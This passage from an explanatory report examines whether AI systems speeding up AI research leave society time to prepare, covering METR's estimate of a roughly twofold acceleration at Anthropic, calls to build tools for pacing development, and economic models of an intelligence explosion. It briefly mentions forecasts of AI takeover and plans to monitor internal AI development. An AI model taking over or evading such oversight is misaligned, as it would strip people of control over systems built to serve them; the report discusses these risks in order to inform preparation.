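# AI that helps build AI: would society have time to prepare?

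## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now use their own AI systems to write software, run experiments and check results for the next generation of systems. The automation of AI research means that AI systems do a growing share of the work of designing, training and testing new ones. Some people argue that this will bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, before safety methods, laws and institutions are ready for it. They conclude that the world should slow AI's part in AI development, or at least acquire the means to do so. Opponents reply that delay would mean more deaths and less wealth, let rivals take the lead, or make the eventual change more abrupt.

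### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. Developers start with an idea for changing the design of the neural network, the data it learns from, or the method of training. Engineers turn the idea into code and try it on small models first, because a full training run uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Ideas that work on small models go into the full run, which adjusts the network's billions of internal numbers until it predicts its training data well. Developers then train the model further, on tasks with feedback, to make it useful and shape its behaviour. Testers measure what it can do and what harm it could cause, and the failures they find suggest ideas for the next model. Every stage uses compute, the computing power needed to train, test and run AI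 systems, and a shortage of it limits how many ideas anyone can try.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which describes how the company uses its Claude models in its own work, divides AI development into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting results, deciding what to try next). AI has taken on more of the engineering than the research. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, and an automated reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged. Claude also runs experiments, but somebody else sets the goal. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the policy writer Dean Ball argues that much of AI research amounts to software engineering, which would make progress in coding matter more than it first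 appears.

People still mostly decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Researchers call this skill research taste, and Anthropic tried to measure how much of it Claude has. Its staff took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. A separate copy of Claude, given the outcome of each session, rated the best April 2026 model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. This sample favoured the models because every human choice in it had room for improvement. On 127 other moments, where the human's move had been strong, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20 percent of the time. These figures are all Anthropic's own, and it cites no outside check of them.

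### Arrival and speed

Much of the debate conflates timelines with takeoff speed. A timeline is the time from now until a stated AI capability exists, while takeoff speed is how fast capabilities grow around and after the arrival of AGI. A short timeline does not imply a fast takeoff. AGI could arrive in 2029 and then improve slowly for decades because chips stay scarce, which would leave little time to prepare for AGI itself but years to adjust to what follows. It could also arrive in 2045 and far surpass human ability within months, which would give society two decades of notice but almost no time to correct a mistake.

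A timeline also needs a named milestone, because forecasters date different events. Among the revised forecasts that Mowshowitz (2026) collected in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano speaks of a potential takeover by AI systems within six to twelve months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 2030. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects AI to surpass leading human AI researchers during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development, according to Daily Maverick's *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences* (2026).

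The acceleration factor is the current rate of AI progress divided by an earlier rate, so at a factor of 2, one year brings as much progress as two years did at the earlier rate. Suppose a capability is six years away at the earlier rate. If the factor stays at 2, the capability arrives in three years. If the factor is 2 in the first year and 4 in the second, it arrives in two years, since 2 + 4 = 6. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit METR, put the factor at Anthropic at about 2, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative.

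A factor that keeps rising because each new system speeds up work on the next would be a sign of recursive self-improvement, a phrase writers use loosely. Broadly, it means a loop in which an AI system helps build a better one, which then helps more. Anthropic reserves the phrase for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, says the world is already in the "early-to-middle stages" of recursive self-improvement. Much of this disagreement is about definitions, since both accept that AI now speeds up AI research and that people still set the direction of the work. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a more substantive disagreement between observers who see today's practice as the early stage of a feedback loop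 and others who see people using better tools. If the loop did speed itself up, the very rapid growth in capabilities that followed would be an intelligence explosion.

### The five premises

The case for slowing down rests on five claims.

1. AI help speeds up AI progress.
2. The speed-up is large.
3. Society feels the result quickly.
4. Preparation cannot speed up as much.
5. Slowing AI progress is possible and worth its cost.

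AI can speed up research work much more than it speeds up overall progress. As Linch points out, progress depends on compute, data and research work, and AI assistance directly speeds up only the research. Easy ideas also run out, and every experiment draws on the same limited stock of chips. Linch compares this to the atomic bomb, where physicists who thought twice as fast would not have halved the time it took to build. So a laboratory can automate most of its coding and still see only a modest rise in its overall rate of progress. By the same reasoning, if AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, research work must have sped up by much more than double.

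Preparation covers the safety methods, security, laws, institutions and public decisions that society needs before it can handle a capability well. It takes more than safe models. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* gives the examples of mass unemployment and the concentration of power, which could happen even if people use a well-behaved system exactly as its developer permits. It says humanity might adapt to such changes, "but only with much more time". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) calls change that speeds up unevenly "asymmetric acceleration", and its list of challenges includes AI takeover, highly destructive technologies and the governance of space.

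A rough inequality shows how the claims fit together. Let *T* be the years until some demanding capability exists at the old rate of progress, *a* the acceleration factor, and *L* the lag before society feels the effect. Let *P* be the years that preparation would take at today's pace, and *b* the factor by which preparation itself speeds up. Society is ready in time if

P/b ≤ T/a + L.

With the invented values *T* = 10, *P* = 8 and *L* = 1, and no acceleration on either side, preparation takes 8 years and society has 11. If only AI progress doubles in speed, society has 6 years to do 8 years' work. The inequality cannot be used as a forecast, because real preparation is many tasks with different deadlines and neither acceleration factor will stay constant. But it shows why a large acceleration factor alone does not prove that time is too short.

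### What opponents deny

A critic can grant that AI greatly speeds up AI research and still reject the conclusion at any of three points.

One reply is that *L* is long because society changes more slowly than laboratories do. Businesses reorganise slowly, regulators take years to approve things, and machines have to operate in a physical world. Anthropic concedes much of this. It says that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward, and that bottlenecks will determine how fast most people experience change. Ball imagines a bystander who watches one sports car pass at 200 miles per hour and another at 300, and hardly notices the difference. In the invented example, a lag of three years instead of one closes the gap exactly. The weakness of this reply is that some harms don't require wide adoption, since one attacker with one capable model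 may be enough to cause them. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy research organisation, raise a different worry. They note that AI companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before release, and that with faster progress, the same delay would give a company a larger power advantage over everyone else.

Another reply is that preparation can speed up too, because the systems that accelerate AI research can also look for software flaws, draft rules and study how to keep AI under control. In the example, doubling *b* along with *a* cuts preparation to 4 years and leaves 2 years to spare. Anthropic reports that Claude-based agents far outperformed two human researchers on one open problem in AI safety, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. It is also unclear how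 much of preparation consists of work like that, since legislatures have to vote and the public has to make up its mind.

These two replies conflict more than their defenders tend to admit. If institutions are slow enough to soften AI's effects on society, they are probably slow to prepare for those effects too. A critic who makes both replies has to say which institutions are slow and which are fast, for instance that companies will take years to adopt AI while security teams adopt it at once.

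The remaining reply accepts that time may be short but denies that slowing down is the remedy. Some who make it think slowing is impossible, because a country or company that held back would let another take the lead. Others think it is possible but would sacrifice too much. Fist and Khan, who favour building the option to slow, warn that a slowdown could delay benefits AI might bring, such as new cures and abundant robotic labour. A further worry is overhang, the unused chips, ideas or other potential that builds up during a delay and allows a sudden jump when it ends. Anthropic takes a middle position. It thinks a slowdown would likely be good if it could work, but fears one that lets "the least cautious actors" catch up. It says it expects it would slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

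The conclusion depends on all five premises, so the argument is less likely to hold than any one of them. If you give each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, you should give the whole set about 33 percent. That is still far from negligible when the possible loss is very large. The argument supports acquiring the ability to slow down more strongly than it supports slowing down today. Fist and Khan reach a similar view and recommend steps that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated.

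### From Good to *Pacing the Frontier*

The idea of the loop predates any machine that could carry it out. Good (1962), a British mathematician, suggested educating a machine, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected an "explosive development in science" to follow. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) sets out his argument more fully. An ultraintelligent machine would surpass any human at every intellectual activity, including machine design, so it could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wrongly thought such a machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century. He favored building it soon. His opening sentence says that human survival "depends on the early construction" of the machine, though he added the condition that it be docile enough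 to tell people how to control it.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, treated the date when greater-than-human intelligence would appear (the timeline) separately from the speed of the change that would follow (takeoff). In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He also wondered what the world would look like a month or two, or even a day or two, after it did. He based the date on the steady improvement of computer hardware, but admitted that he had only analogies for the speed, chiefly the rise of humankind. He also gave an early version of the case against slowing down, arguing that the competitive advantage of advances in automation is so strong that a law forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

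Calls to slow down came much later. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act. During the pause, developers and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols, while policymakers created new regulators, systems for tracking large pools of compute, and liability rules. The letter has 31,810 signatures, according to the institute's page, but no leading laboratory adopted the pause. The proposal covered systems based on how powerful they were, and the letter did not single out the use of AI in AI research.

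That became the subject of *Pacing the Frontier*, a 28 July 2026 statement by employees of frontier AI companies. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI improves, without necessarily stopping it. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet. News coverage was inconsistent on this point. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), a CNN report, said that staff had urged the government to slow the pace, whereas *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described tools for use if slowing ever became necessary. Mowshowitz observed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the narrower request let people sign without thinking that the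 moment to intervene had come, and without endorsing a particular view of the risks.

An early copy lists 1,171 signatories, and the programmer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324. They include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist; Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety work at Google; and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines. OpenAI and Anthropic also made supportive statements as companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

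Some of the people calling for a way to slow AI development are also building the systems, which lends weight to their account of what those systems can do but also gives them a stake in how any slowdown would work. Their personal comments differ in urgency. Leo Gao of OpenAI wants coordination to slow the race, while Schulman would like laboratories to start designing mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved. The joint text concedes that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of AI development across the whole frontier. It does not estimate how much automation will accelerate progress, which it calls "hard to predict exactly".

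## How much is AI speeding up AI development today?

The most detailed outside estimate comes from METR, which said in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks Anthropic's own use of AI probably explains most of the change. Its staff would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. At 1.3 times, Anthropic would make less than four extra months of progress in a year, while at 3 times it would make two extra years' worth.

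### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessors, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. The assessors took no payment but accepted free tokens (the units in which companies meter language model use) and used most of them to analyse the data.

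Most of the evidence that could be published concerns Anthropic's scores on a capability index. A benchmark, meaning a standard set of test tasks, stops being informative once models solve nearly all of it. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates how hard each benchmark is and how able each model is. This puts old and new models on one scale even when few tests suit both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview describes the company's own version, the AECI, as an "internal fork" of Epoch's.

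METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval doesn't cover every choice the analysts made, and varying the method, benchmarks and models gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The date used to divide the two periods matters a great deal when few models come after it. In spring 2026, Anthropic did a similar calculation and got 1.86 when it divided the data at Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 when it divided them at Opus 4.6. The assessors had several more months of data. Their range of 1.3 to 3 is an overall judgement that also draws on evidence they could not publish.

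Some of the newest scores belong to models that nobody outside Anthropic could use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs finished between July and October 2026. Anthropic had reported a factor of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the assessors got a higher figure because they included newer, unreleased models. On his blog, thezvi, Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there was one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

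Larger training runs usually produce better models, so more compute is the obvious alternative explanation, but it could explain a faster rate of progress only if compute had also grown faster than before. Anthropic's compute was already growing before October 2025, so the old rate of progress included the effect of that growth. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story by Chan and Huamani, reports that the assessors could "confidently" rule out this explanation. They had Anthropic's records of training compute in many areas of its work, which are not public.

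It is harder to say how much of the acceleration is due to AI. Bot Mutiny gives the assessors' guess as about 80 percent, which they call substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, this would mean that without AI it would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate. Luisa Rodriguez, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, sets out the public evidence for this guess. The acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code alone for hours. Researchers also told the assessors that AI had sped up their areas a lot, and one described promising directions that emerged because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but in her account none of these explains why it lasted.

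The timing of the acceleration is weak evidence by itself that AI was the main cause. The assessors think that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Progress has also sped up before without much automation of AI research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index, across all companies, began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024. It links the change to reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) and to greater use of reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. A new training method can evidently produce an acceleration about as large as the one at Anthropic, so the case for AI as the main cause depends heavily on what the assessors saw inside the company.

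METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. It removed more than half of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The assessors kept the right to disclose the removals and to say whether their findings depended on the missing material. They concede that the public must rely on their judgement more than would be ideal, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

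Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The second reason is serious if you think faster progress is dangerous, but it also suits a company that was about to sell shares to the public. He accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, and said many of the conclusions matched his own.

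The assessors depend on AI companies for access, and they acknowledge that they could lose some of it by criticising redactions. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. Bot Mutiny reports that a colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed this person's work. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. None of this suggests an obvious bias towards a high estimate, and according to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected to find substantial acceleration.

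### Objections to the estimate

The philosopher Toby Ord estimates a factor of about 1.4 from the same scores. He argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Compute can grow at a steady average rate while the size of the largest run grows in steps. If the measurement period starts shortly before a step, the slope will be steeper than the long-run trend.

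Figures Anthropic published in spring 2026 make Ord's reading plausible. Its models had been gaining about 14 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored nearly 6 points above that trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about 1 point above it. At 1.9 times the old rate, the models would gain about 27 points in a year. Subtracting 6 points as a one-off effect of size leaves 21, or 1.5 times the old rate. This is a rough check, not Ord's own calculation, and it attributes the whole jump to size even though AI assistance might have contributed.

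The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, and that the index was just the part left unredacted. Rodriguez adds that the redacted evidence made the assessors take the doubling more seriously. They may be right, but readers have to trust evidence they can't examine.

The later models allow a reply to Ord that relies less on trust. If Mythos had been a single jump and progress had then returned to its old pace, adding newer models should have lowered the estimate, but it rose from 1.7 to 1.9. Ord could answer that the newer models also came from unusually large runs, but a series of such runs would begin to look like the faster growth in compute that the assessors say they ruled out. A factor of 1.4 is still possible and falls within the assessors' own range.

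Another objection is that Anthropic was catching up. When the assessors included models from all developers, their estimate fell to 1.4, which matches the figure Ord reached by a different method. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, making its later growth look too fast. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, in which case the rivals' scores overstate their abilities and the comparison is misleading. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested part of this with public data. Rodriguez says he expected to cast doubt on the doubling but ended up convinced of it.

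The all-developer figure may matter more than Anthropic's for estimating how much time society has. If a company doubles its speed by learning what its competitors already know, the frontier does not advance twice as fast. But once the company has caught up, the same speed would push the frontier forward.

The index also consists of well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade automatically, such as coding problems with definite answers. It leaves out tasks like deciding which research project deserves a year of work. Developers can train models intensively on automatically graded tasks because each attempt gets a quick, clear score, so progress on them may be faster than progress on messier work. The assessors list this among the reasons they could be overestimating the acceleration. They could also be underestimating it, because growth on the index has sometimes understated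 growth in real-world effects. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where growth in benchmark scores has not sped up much even though AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

Better tests would help, but they are becoming harder to make. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) draws on METR's tests of public models to conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Anthropic's index has a related problem, since the company's newest models score close to the maximum on more and more of the benchmarks behind it.

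### Faster staff and faster progress

Anthropic's employees report gains much larger than a doubling. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, users of its most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. According to The Indian Express, that was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that the assessors treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

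AI speeds up a company's progress by less than it speeds up coding, for two reasons. First, coding is only part of a researcher's job. If she spends half her time writing code and AI makes that part ten times faster, her job takes 55 percent of the old time (5 percent for coding and 50 percent for everything else), so she is 1.8 times as fast. Second, she and her colleagues share a limited number of chips, so the company's progress speeds up by less than a factor of 1.8.

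Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a best guess that AI progress would be about 1.75 times faster if staff worked as if they were four times faster. METR's central guess is that AI alone would speed up progress by a factor of 1.8. If Redwood's relationship held at other speeds, that would require staff to work a little over four times as fast. Redwood called a fourfold gain from Mythos very unlikely. So if the doubling is real and AI caused most of it, either AI now helps researchers far more than Redwood thought likely for Mythos, or progress depends more on their labour than Redwood's formula assumes.

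A randomised trial that METR ran in 2025 is one reason to doubt self-reports. Sixteen experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly chose which tasks could be done with AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. But the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, according to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Experts in economics and machine learning had also predicted large time savings.

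The slowdown is out of date as a measure of current tools, because the developers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR said in a February 2026 update that developers probably did work faster with newer tools, but that it could no longer measure the gain reliably, partly because some were unwilling to do tasks without AI. The finding about perception is still relevant. People who had just finished the work were wrong about whether AI had saved them any time, which is a good reason not to take a reported twelvefold gain literally.

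Careful surveys produce smaller numbers. In a survey METR published in May 2026, participants' median estimates were that AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 and their speed by 3. The gap makes sense, because people who can write code quickly will also write code that was hardly worth writing before. Respondents thought that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. These figures still rely on memories and impressions, so they have the same weakness that the trial exposed.

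Counts of code avoid that weakness but are hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to this figure and found in every one that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. His result assumes that each line is as good and as concise as the lines people wrote before 2025. If AI writes longer code for the same job, the gain is smaller. He notes that colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and that only Claude had checked his mathematics.

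### How much of the research AI can lead

Developers have also begun to measure the share of their research that AI does with little help. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". That share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, though people still supervise the work. Anthropic produced these figures itself, using its own models to make the ratings.

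Claude's share of the progress could be smaller than its quarter share of the work if it leads many small tasks while people do the few that determine whether the next model is any good. This would fit the assessors' interviews, in which staff said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. Bot Mutiny reports that the assessors concluded AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training fully on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

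OpenAI makes a comparable claim. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. OpenAI's next goal is a system that can itself advance deep learning and AI safety research. The Indian Express reports that the company hopes to have one by March 2028. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has not had an outside assessment of its acceleration.

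Kirgis and colleagues ran a small independent test, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of their papers. A further run on one of the questions with an OpenAI model had much the same result. Two cases can't establish a general rate of failure, and Anthropic's newest internal models are more capable than the ones in the study. But the result suggests why a company could automate much of its engineering and still need people to decide what is worth finding out.

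### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough for the company to make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans by then to monitor everything that happens in its internal AI development and to have made its AI much harder to steal. Announcing that it has crossed the threshold brings expensive duties, so the company has a reason to be cautious about doing so.

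Anthropic's early evidence was thin. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research because it could not easily replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. One of them had never directly answered the key question. In its review of the same report, METR (2026) said that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk and that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR also faulted Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research well before fully automating it.

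By August Anthropic was directly measuring how much AI sped up its research. In its public risk report, it acknowledged that the speedup was considerable but put it below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report that was less confident. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR's staff calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. They suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

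The criticism is fair, because no method in use can distinguish 1.97 from 2 when reasonable changes to the analysis move the result by several tenths. Anthropic's public wording was accurate about its central estimate but did not indicate how close that estimate was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models it had on 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic intends as an early warning. Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, read the full assessment and Anthropic's policy and said it looked as if the company had already crossed the threshold.

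Anthropic accepted this conclusion in November 2026, when it said in a filing for a planned share sale that it had crossed the threshold, according to Rodriguez. It cited both its current pace and what it expected from its next models. It did not commit to any particular response in the filing, saying only that it was evaluating the implications. Anthropic could perhaps have waited a little longer to say it had crossed the threshold, because METR's central guess puts the company at about 1.8 if the threshold counts only the acceleration that AI causes. McCandlish had promised a report with the company's own analysis of its pace and where it stood against its policy.

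## How far could the feedback loop shorten the time left?

A one-time doubling in the rate of AI progress would halve the time before any given capability arrives, but a speedup that kept growing would shorten it much more. The blog Planned Obsolescence explained, when GPT-4 was still a current model, that the speedup can start growing well before any machine is better than people at everything, because researchers hand over whatever tasks existing models can do. Milestones then arrive sooner than people expect, and later ones follow more quickly.

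### Six years at a rising pace

Suppose, purely for illustration, that AGI is six years away at the old pace of progress. If AI sped up progress by a constant factor of 2, AGI would arrive in three years. If the factor instead started at 2 and rose smoothly, doubling every year, the first *t* years would bring 2(2^*t* − 1)/ln 2 years of progress at the old pace. That total reaches six when *t* is about 1.6, so AGI would arrive in about 1.6 years.

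| Old-pace progress | Time taken if the factor stays at 2 | Time taken if it starts at 2 and doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| First two years | 12 months | 9.1 months |
| Middle two years | 12 months | 5.9 months |
| Last two years | 12 months | 4.4 months |
| All six | 3 years | 1.6 years |

The final stretch before AGI shrinks the most, which is a problem for anyone who plans to act only once AGI looks close. In this example, a government that waits until AGI looks two years away, judging by the old pace, would have about 19 weeks. After AGI, progress that would have taken six years at the old pace would take about nine months, so the short timeline comes with a fast takeoff.

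METR estimated that Anthropic's current factor was between 1.3 and 3. If the factor stayed constant, AGI would be 4.6 years away at the bottom of that range and two years away at the top. If it doubled yearly, those times would fall to 2.1 and 1.3 years. With a factor that started at 2 and doubled yearly, AGI would arrive only nine months later if it were twelve years away at the old pace instead of six. How fast the factor rises may therefore matter more than how far away AGI is, but METR's estimate of the average pace since October 2025 can't establish the rate of increase.

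### When improvement feeds on itself

Economists have a standard model of research that they can apply to this question. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use *A* for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how little compute it takes to train a model to a given level. By one measure, the compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Let *R* be research effort, which includes people, AI systems doing research, and the chips they use for experiments. In a simple version of the model,

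growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^*a* × *A*^(−*b*),

where *c* is a constant. The exponent *a* measures how much extra effort helps. (It is not the acceleration factor, for which the same letter stood in the earlier inequality.) It is less than 1 if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work. The exponent *b* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the software improves. When people do all the research, the growth rate falls unless *R* keeps growing, and companies have kept it growing by hiring staff and buying chips.

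If AI systems supply the effort, so that *R* grows in proportion to *A*, the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(*a* − *b*). Each doubling of *A* then multiplies the growth rate by 2^*a* because effort doubles, and divides it by 2^*b* because ideas get harder to find. With *a* at 0.6 and *b* at 0.4, the growth rate rises by 15 percent with each doubling. If the two values are swapped, it falls by 13 percent, even though AI is doing all the work.

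So progress accelerates only when the ratio *a*/*b*, which economists call the return to research, is greater than 1. Cunningham and colleagues point out that full automation therefore need not bring the intelligence explosion that Good predicted, because it doesn't stop ideas from getting harder to find.

While progress is steady, the return to research equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Anson Ho of Epoch AI and his co-authors estimated in 2024 that efficiency in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) was tripling every year. Staff numbers and chips have also been growing about threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the return at 1, the boundary between acceleration and slowdown.

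That value depends heavily on the estimate of software progress used. If research effort grew threefold, a later estimate by Ho of a tenfold gain per year across all stages of training gives a ratio of 2.1. Another estimate for all stages, 3.5-fold, gives 1.1, and an estimate of 2.5-fold for pretraining at the largest scale gives 0.8. The growth in research effort, which is the ratio's denominator, is at least as uncertain. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months, so effort there may have grown much faster than threefold. Cunningham and colleagues cite no outside check of OpenAI's figure.

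The most prominent recent paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), favours a higher ratio. Chan and Winter wrote it with colleagues including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, who has worked on models of this kind for years. 董 reports in *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that the paper uses historical data from three areas of AI research and gives central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9. All of these are above 1, but software that improved steadily in the past could approach a natural ceiling, and then the ratio would fall.

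The paper also estimates that if AI research became fully automatic and the return stayed similar, progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half. A year's work at today's pace would then take about five weeks. According to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary by GovAI, the policy research group where Chan works, developers could run many copies of an automated researcher in parallel, adding the equivalent of millions of people to a field that now has thousands working at the frontier.

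In the simple model, such a rise would be uneven. If the pace rises tenfold in 18 months with *a* and *b* constant, it takes ten months to double, but only the last two months to go from five times the starting pace to ten times. About two months later, the formula gives an infinite pace. That is physically impossible, so the exponents must change at some point, though the formula doesn't predict when.

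### A thousand times the researchers, the same chips

A limited supply of chips is the most likely reason for the exponents to change. An AI researcher with a good idea still needs chips to test it, and a company can copy its AI researchers far faster than anyone can build chip factories.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. At an elasticity of zero, researchers and chips are like drivers and buses, where extra drivers without extra buses achieve nothing. At a high elasticity, clever researchers can make up for missing chips by choosing their experiments better. Let *L* be the amount of research labour and *K* the compute for experiments, both set to 1 today. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights,

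research output = 1 / (0.5/*L* + 0.5/*K*).

Output today is 1. If *L* grows without limit while *K* stays at 1, the first term approaches zero and output approaches 1/0.5, or 2. Adding researchers alone can therefore at most double output.

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the researchers | Output with 1,000 times the researchers | Output with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
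| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

Going from thousands of researchers to millions is roughly a thousandfold increase. It would multiply research output by 2 or by 266, depending on a number that nobody has measured well.

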